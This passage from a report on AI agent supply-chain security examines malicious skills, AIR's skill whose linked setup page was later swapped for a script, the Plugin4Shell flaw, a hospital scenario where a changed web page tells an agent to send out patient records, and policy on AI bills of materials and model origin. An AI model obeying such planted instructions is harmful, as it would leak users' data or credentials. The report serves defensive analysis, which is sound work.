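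Much higher figures usually count something other than malicious skills. Li and colleagues cite a scan that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills, but a vulnerability can be an honest author's mistake. Still, a rate of 0.2% understates the risk to users if attackers can push their skills to the top of the rankings.

VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service that supplies one of ClawHub's scanners, had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills by early February and judged hundreds of them malicious. It had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each skill's SKILL.md and the files it refers to, then summarise what the skill does, regardless of what it claims to do. By October the sample had grown to 35,878 skills. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (VirusTotal, 2026) used that sample to study skills that hide part of their text from the people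 who check them.

### AIR's skill with a changing link

In June 2026 the security company AIR tested a skill whose own files contained nothing malicious. The skill was presented as a way to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool, and it included an instruction for the agent to follow the setup steps at a linked address. AIR controlled that address, which at first led to Google's real documentation. A popular collection with about 36,000 stars on GitHub accepted the skill, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, according to The Hacker News (2026).

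AIR then replaced the linked page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR only the user's e-mail address, so the company could count the agents it had reached.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, including some on company accounts. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills at the time. Li and colleagues write that AIR obtained control of these agents, but the script only collected addresses. The claim that AIR could have done far more comes from AIR itself.

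There is better evidence for the method than for the number. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the skill file in September, while it was still public, and found no malicious line in it. Its setup steps were much like those a careful author would write for a new tool. Only the address was wrong, and few users would have known the right one.

The scanners had examined the whole package and judged it correctly, but the harmful instructions weren't in it yet. Li and colleagues cite another AIR scan, in which 17,822 of 142,836 skills (about 12%) took instructions from at least one outside source that could change. That figure also comes from a company with a product to sell, but the practice is clearly common among honest authors.

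### Clones with 1.7 million installs

In August 2026, Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells agent security, found attackers cloning skills and copying their names on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the clones did nothing harmful until they had collected many downloads. The attackers then added instructions to gather passwords and keys for cloud services and send them away.

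One family of clones had more than 1.7 million installs in total. This is not the number of users, and some of the installs probably date from when the clones were harmless. Zenity couldn't determine how many people had lost data.

Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, in less than twelve hours according to Li and colleagues. Removal couldn't help people who already had a copy, because a skill is a folder on the user's own computer and the registry can't recall it. Deleting the folder may not be enough either. *MalSkillBench* describes a ClawHub skill that changed the agent's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

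### Plugin4Shell

Pinning is the usual defence against add-ons that change after review. A marketplace reviews one version of a plug-in and records its hash, and the agent should then install only that version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) used the hash to request the reviewed version from the plug-in's repository but never confirmed that the files they received matched the hash.

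Someone who controlled the repository could therefore make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a plug-in without the user doing anything. The flaw was that the agent did not compare the code it received with the pinned version, as the last step in checking a signed model does.

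In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) reports that AIR informed the companies in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. Microsoft hadn't released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

AIR says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, meaning agents that ran the affected software, not agents that were attacked. An attacker also needed control of a plug-in's repository. AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with postmark-mcp and ClawHub unless only flaws in the installer count. But AIR is right that marketplaces couldn't fully solve the problem, because the files arrive on the user's computer and only software there can check them.

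Red Hat (2026), which sells enterprise software, warned in August that plug-ins for Claude Code came with no fixed version or hash, so anyone who reinstalled one got whatever its repository contained that day. AIR describes marketplaces that do pin their plug-ins, so the two accounts probably concern different ways of distributing them.

### What the scanners agree on

ClawHub scans skills with VirusTotal, a language model, and a program that searches the files for suspicious patterns. *After the Party* (2026) compared the results for the 61,990 skills that all three had scanned. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. The language model alone flagged 15,874.

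A hospital that rejected every flagged skill would lose 39% of the marketplace. If it rejected only skills with three flags, it would lose 0.7% but accept any harmful skill that even one scanner missed. Some disagreement is to be expected because the scanners look for different things, but the user still has to decide which one is right.

*Context Matters* (2026) also found inconsistent results, and recommends examining the repository that a skill comes from as well as the skill itself. A request for broad access that looks alarming on its own may make sense in the context of the whole project. *ClawHub Security Signals* proposes leaving the disputed cases to human reviewers. Trail of Bits, which sells security services, concludes in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that organisations can't rely on scanning and should instead choose their sources, fix versions and control who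 may update them.

Rescanning a skill later helps with some of these problems. A second scan could have caught the clones on skills.sh after the attackers added their instructions, and scanners improve over time. But a scanner that examines only the skill's own files would have cleared AIR's skill every time. A scanner that also followed the link might have caught the problem, though a page's owner can change the page a minute after the scan.

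### Publisher identity, signatures and pins

Requiring publishers to verify their identities would have made the ClawHub campaign harder, because the attackers would have needed a dozen convincing identities. Verification would also make it harder to pass off a clone as the original. It does little to stop a publisher who turns malicious later, as with postmark-mcp, though it lets victims identify who was responsible.

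Knowing who uploaded a skill also doesn't show that the downloaded files are the ones they published. NVIDIA says many registries can show who uploaded a skill, but far fewer let a developer check that the files are unchanged. NVIDIA signs its own skills in the OpenSSF format that developers also use for model weights. According to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, one signature covers the whole folder, including SKILL.md, the scripts and the reference files.

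A signature would help most when someone takes over a genuine skill, because the new owner of its repository couldn't sign as the previous owner. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were open to takeover through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents by its own count. But a signature's value depends on the review that came before it. NVIDIA treats scanning, evaluation and signing as separate tasks, and uses the signature to show that the published skill is the one that was reviewed.

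Pinning protects against the original publisher too, provided the agent makes the comparison that was missing in Plugin4Shell. But someone has to review each update before moving the pin. Li and colleagues suggest asking for approval again only when an update changes the skill substantially, since people asked to approve every correction will soon stop reading them.

A pin also has to cover everything the skill uses. In January 2026 SafeDep, which sells supply-chain security, demonstrated an attack using a script that named a Python package without fixing its version. The package could become malicious after the review without any change to the skill's own files or their hash. Fixing the package's version prevents this attack and takes the author little work.

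An agent can often write to the folder that holds its skills, so it may be able to edit them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a skill stay unchanged during a session. A person would have to approve any change the agent tries to make, and the skill would have to pass its checks again before the next session.

### When the hospital's skill reads a web page

Suppose the hospital's skill has the agent read the publisher's page of formatting rules before writing a discharge letter. The hospital reviewed both the skill and the page and found nothing wrong. A year later the publisher lets its web domain lapse, and the new owner adds an instruction to the page for the agent to send the patient's full record to an outside address. The table compares this with a change to the skill's own files.

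| Defence | Someone changes the skill's files | Someone changes the linked page |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher | The name stays the same | The name stays the same |
| Signature on the folder | The check fails, unless the publisher signed the change | The signature stays valid |
| Pinned hash, compared with the files | The check fails | The hash still matches |
| Rescan of the files | May find the change | Covers the same files as before |
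| Limits on what the skill can reach | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage |

Only the last defence still works when the linked page changes. If the skill can read one patient's medication list and file a draft letter, but can't send messages, the agent can't follow the new instruction. The hospital also has to restrict how the agent fetches the page, because the request itself can carry data out. Allowing only one fixed address, with nothing added to it, would prevent that.

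But the new page could instead contain an instruction to leave a drug out of the letter. The agent could do this with the access the skill already has, so no sandbox would stop it, and the patient's safety would depend on the clinician who reads the draft.

The hospital can avoid the problem by copying the formatting rules into the skill's folder and blocking access to the page. It can then review, sign and pin the copy like any other file. Someone has to update the copy when the rules change, but formatting rules for letters don't change often. This wouldn't work for a skill whose purpose is to fetch current information, such as the latest drug-safety warnings.

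### Confinement or verification

The case for putting confinement first is that verification has to succeed for every file, package and linked page, while confinement can work without anyone knowing which of them is malicious. Trent argues that people should treat a coding agent as untrusted code, run it in a sandbox and keep long-lived credentials away from it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) turns this into a rule. If D(s) is the access that skill s declares, the sandbox intercepts each action a and

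> allows a only if the access that a requires is within D(s)

This would close the consent gap, because the skill could no longer use anything in A \ D. However, the skill's author writes the declaration, so a malicious author can declare broad access, and someone still has to judge whether a letter-writing skill needs it. That judgement is also a form of verification, but reading a short list of permissions is easier than working out everything a page of text might lead an agent to do.

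Opponents reply that an agent is useful because it can do things nobody listed in advance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that strict sandboxes don't suit skills that need unrestricted internet access or need to read and write files anywhere in a project. Asking the user about each exception isn't a good solution either, because people who see too many requests approve them all without reading, as happened with early Android permissions.

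*SkillScope* (2026) tries to reduce this loss by setting the limits separately for each task. It allows an action only if the user's current request permits it and the task requires it. A skill for PDF files could open the report that the user asked it to summarise, but not the tax return in the same folder. However, a program has to decide what each task requires, and it will sometimes allow too much or too little.

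Confinement reduces an agent's usefulness more when its work is more varied. The hospital's skill does two things, so an agent confined to those can still do everything the hospital wants. Confinement should therefore be the hospital's first measure, along with a reviewed and pinned copy of the skill's text to protect the content of the letters.

A programmer's agent is harder to confine because it has to edit files, run commands and install packages. A sandbox that allows all this also exposes the project to a malicious skill, so choosing and checking skills matters more. But an agent can usually edit a project without the keys to the company's cloud account, which were among the things the clones on skills.sh searched for.

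## From 2025: component lists and rules on origin

An organisation has to know it has an add-on before it can confine or check it. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. When two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared in March 2026, a company with a current list for each product could have searched the lists for those version numbers in a few minutes.

The US Department of Commerce set out the minimum contents of a component list for ordinary software in 2021: the supplier, the component's name, version and any other identifiers, its dependencies, who wrote the list and when. A list for an AI system also needs entries for models and datasets. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have added them.

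CycloneDX lists a model as a component with a name, version, supplier, licence and hashes. A "pedigree" field lists the models it descends from. An attached model card covers the learning method, task, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. Datasets have their own entries, which cover their contents, any sensitive data, and who owns and looks after them.

SPDX 3.0 has similar fields and adds others, such as training settings, energy consumption and a safety risk assessment. Its dataset entries cover size, collection method, known biases and steps taken to anonymise the data. Separate "trained on" and "tested on" links connect a model to its datasets.

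Much of this is optional. CycloneDX requires only a type and a name for each component, so a valid list can contain almost no information.

### The hospital's list

Tan and colleagues suggest also using a CycloneDX list to record claims about a release: its file format, whether it contains custom code, what scanners found, and which permissions it needs. The table combines these claims with the standard fields for the hospital's system.

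| Field | Where the hospital gets the entry | Can it verify the entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the quantized model | Computes it | Yes |
| File format, chat template, scripts | Opens the files | Yes |
| Versions of the model-running program and its libraries | Reads them from the server | Yes |
| Medical exam score | Repackager's web page | Yes, if it has the questions and reruns the exam |
| Original model | Repackager's web page | Only by repeating the conversion |
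| Original model's training data | Developer's documentation, if any | No |
| Adapter's training data | The company that trained it | No, unless the company allows an audit |
| Adapter's base model | The company that trained it | Partly, by testing whether the two work together |
| Permissions the skill needs | Skill's description | Yes, by running it in a sandbox with only those permissions |
| Developer's country | Developer's website | Partly, from company registers |

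The hospital can check most entries about the files on its server, but it has to copy most entries about how other people made those files. A reader can't tell the checked entries from the copied ones, even if the hospital signs the list, so the hospital should note the source of each entry.

The list is still useful when some entries are unverified. If a developer announces that one of its models has a backdoor, the hospital can find every system listed as derived from that model, though it will miss any system whose supplier misreported which model it was derived from.

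Software can fill in the copied fields automatically, but that doesn't make them more reliable. ALOHA, for example, builds component lists for models on Hugging Face from the information uploaded with them. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, object that such a tool doesn't monitor training, so it can't detect a substituted file or an undeclared step.

### AIBoMGen

Their alternative is to have the training platform write the list. The developer hands over the data, the starting model and the settings, and a platform run by someone else does the training:

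1. The developer submits the job through a restricted interface, which accepts files and settings but no code.
2. A worker machine downloads the inputs and trains the model in an isolated container, using a workflow that the platform's operator has approved.
3. The worker records the software environment and computes the hashes of the data, the finished model, the test results and the logs.
4. It puts the hashes into a signed in-toto record, writes a CycloneDX list that refers to the record, and signs the list.

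Anyone with the platform's public key can check both signatures and compare a file with its recorded hash. If the hospital's adapter came from such a platform, the entry for its training data would rely on the platform operator's claim instead of the company's.

Vandendriessche and colleagues timed this on one computer with a consumer graphics chip. They trained a model for 5 to 100 passes through its data, which took 13 to 231 seconds. Producing the list took about 0.4 seconds each time, or 3% of the shortest job and less than 0.2% of the longest. Hashing takes longer for bigger files. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 140 GB model would take a little over two minutes, which is still negligible compared with the time needed to train it.

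The main drawback is that developers can use the platform only for classification and regression on tables and images, with one software library, TensorFlow. It can't train a language-model adapter. It also doesn't allow custom scripts, which most industrial training relies on, because a script running on the worker could falsify the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the system a proof of concept that isn't meant for production, and suggest that trusted execution environments could later allow more freedom.

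They state several other limits. The platform accepts a poisoned dataset in the correct format because it doesn't judge what a model would learn from the data. An attacker who breaks out of the container could tamper with the training, and one who steals the signing key, which all lists share, could forge lists. The record stops at the end of training, and nothing yet links one model's list to the lists of its ancestors. Anyone tracing the descendants of LAION-5B would have needed those links.

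The platform also depends on suppliers, including Trivy, the scanner it uses to check its worker images. Attackers compromised Trivy in March 2026 and used it to reach LiteLLM. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding hashes of the platform's own code to each list, which would at least show which version of the platform made the observations.

The hospital's adapter also raises a privacy problem, because the company would have to send the clinical letters to the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues imagine a government consumer-protection agency backing such a service. A hospital might accept this more readily than a start-up's service, but it would still be handing over the letters.

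### Disclosure duties in law

Few developers would go to this trouble unless they had to. Two European Union laws require some disclosure, but neither requires anything like an AIBoMGen list.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. It also covers open-weight models, many of which are exempt from other documentation requirements in the Act.

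In the European Commission's template, providers list the main public datasets, describe licensed and user data in general terms, and give information about scraped websites. For scraped text, they list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Small companies can list fewer.

This tells a buyer roughly what went into a model, but it wouldn't help much against poisoning. The 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues could all come from a site far too small to make the list. The summary also contains no hashes that would tie it to a particular version of the data.

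The Commission's AI Office supervises the duty and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. It can also demand information from a provider and evaluate a model. The Act's preamble says the office should monitor whether providers have published a summary, without checking the training data work by work for copyright compliance. The office therefore checks that the summary exists and looks complete, but the summary's accuracy depends mostly on the provider, at least until a complaint leads to an investigation.

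The maker of the hospital's adapter probably does not have to provide a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training an adapter takes a tiny fraction of the original's computing power.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software, sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies, and take due care when they include third-party components.

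In the stack that Cesarano and Monperrus assembled, about 41% of the packages were top-level dependencies, so a list limited to them would omit more than half. The Act also doesn't prescribe fields for weights or training data, and it doesn't cover volunteers who publish free software without a commercial purpose. The hospital's repackager may be one of these volunteers.

Manufacturers keep the list with their technical documentation and don't have to publish it, but a market surveillance authority can ask for it. For most products the manufacturer assesses its own compliance, so usually nobody outside the company will compare the list with the product.

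Official guidance written specifically for AI component lists is voluntary, so nobody checks a list unless a customer insists on it. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries began working on a common approach in 2025, led by Germany and Italy.

### An American rule for American AI

Governments also use a much shorter piece of information, a model's country of origin. Using it requires no cryptography, and a purchasing officer can write it into a contract.

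The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, published a draft contract clause on 6 March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as systems developed and produced in the United States. It would also have banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

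A contractor would have had to disclose its AI systems within 30 days of winning the contract and, when asked, use existing commercial documents to show compliance. The government reserved the right to test the system for bias, truthfulness and safety. These tests could not establish where the system came from, so proof of origin would have depended on the documents.

The ban was also hard to obey. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) interpret the ban as covering foreign parts of open-source models. If it also covered software libraries, a contractor would have needed to know the nationalities of thousands of volunteer programmers.

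In its second draft, on 17 June, GSA told contractors to "maximize the use of" models under American jurisdiction and control, and allowed incidental foreign components that posed no risk of foreign control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and NVIDIA were among those objecting to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. NVIDIA's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

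The final version took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, contractors show compliance through contract terms, statements from subcontractors and records of their own inquiries. This evidence is still what suppliers say about themselves. Contractors must also use their best efforts in choosing subcontractors and report a material violation within 72 hours.

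Under the final clause, contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements on to a "fully open" model, one whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A model with only its weights public doesn't qualify. GSA cares less about which country controls a model when outsiders can inspect everything. That is sensible, but publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained on it and nothing else.

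### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The stated scope of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) is the models' origin, data and training, and how companies acquire them. The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

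Garbarino and Moolenaar argue that a company adopting a Chinese model also takes on the influence of the people who trained it, "including their priorities, assumptions, and choices", and that these developers increasingly answer to Beijing. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of their twelve recommendations. They say Congress should support an American open-weight alternative, create an AI bill of materials and a model provenance standard, have Chinese models evaluated systematically, and bar those models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

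Some of their evidence has little to do with which model a company runs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It also describes a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyber exploits by itself. Those are good reasons to worry about what attackers can download, but an American bank that avoids DeepSeek is just as exposed to an attacker who uses it.

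### What origin can tell a buyer

The better argument for an origin rule starts from the weakness of backdoor tests, which a dishonest developer can run before publishing. The country tells a buyer which government could have put pressure on the developer. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a probability π that a developer planted a backdoor, and a scanner that never flags clean models finds a fraction d of such backdoors. After a clean scan, the probability is

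> π × (1 − d) / (1 − π × d)

Suppose π is 1 in 100 for a developer under pressure from a hostile government and 1 in 1,000 for another. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the scanner finds 99% of backdoors, a clean scan lowers the probability that the first developer's model has a backdoor to about 1 in 10,000, which makes it safer than the second developer's unscanned model. If the scanner finds only 10%, a clean scan lowers the probability only to 1 in 111. With poor tests, the buyer's estimate after a clean scan depends almost entirely on what the buyer believed about the developer beforehand.

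Critics answer that the country of origin describes the developer, not the weights. An outsider can plant a backdoor in an American model through poisoned web pages, and a Chinese model can be free of backdoors. Direct tests, such as the US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, at least measure something about the model itself. The objection is right, but it doesn't defeat the argument from weak tests, because a buyer who can't examine the weights properly still has to choose a model. It does mean that an approved country is a poor reason to skip the tests that exist.

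Origin can also be hard to define. Garbarino and Moolenaar find that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. Listing a single country of origin for such a model would omit either its Chinese developer or its American sources.

The two chairs themselves raise the most damaging objection, which is practical. Anyone can download a model, and it can then be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any mention of its source. They also found that much of the existing use is hard to track. A contractor could buy a fine-tuned model from a company in Ohio, declare it American in good faith and still be running Chinese weights. Careful buyers would comply with a ban, but it would be most likely to miss models whose sellers had hidden or forgotten where they came from.

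Weights can sometimes help identify which earlier model a model was built from. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of them close to the base model's, so an investigator who suspects a particular ancestor can compare the two sets of weights number by number. This requires access to both sets and a good guess about which ancestor to try. It doesn't work on a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because the two models' weights needn't be similar.

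In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members have a commercial interest in cheap models, but other organisations have an interest in them too, such as a hospital that can't afford an expensive model and doesn't want to send its patients' notes to an outside company.

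For that hospital, the country of origin belongs in the component list as one more copied entry. The hospital can reasonably use it to choose between two models with equally thin documentation. It shouldn't outweigh a signed release, a conversion the hospital can repeat or a test of the exact file, since each of those concerns the model the hospital will run.
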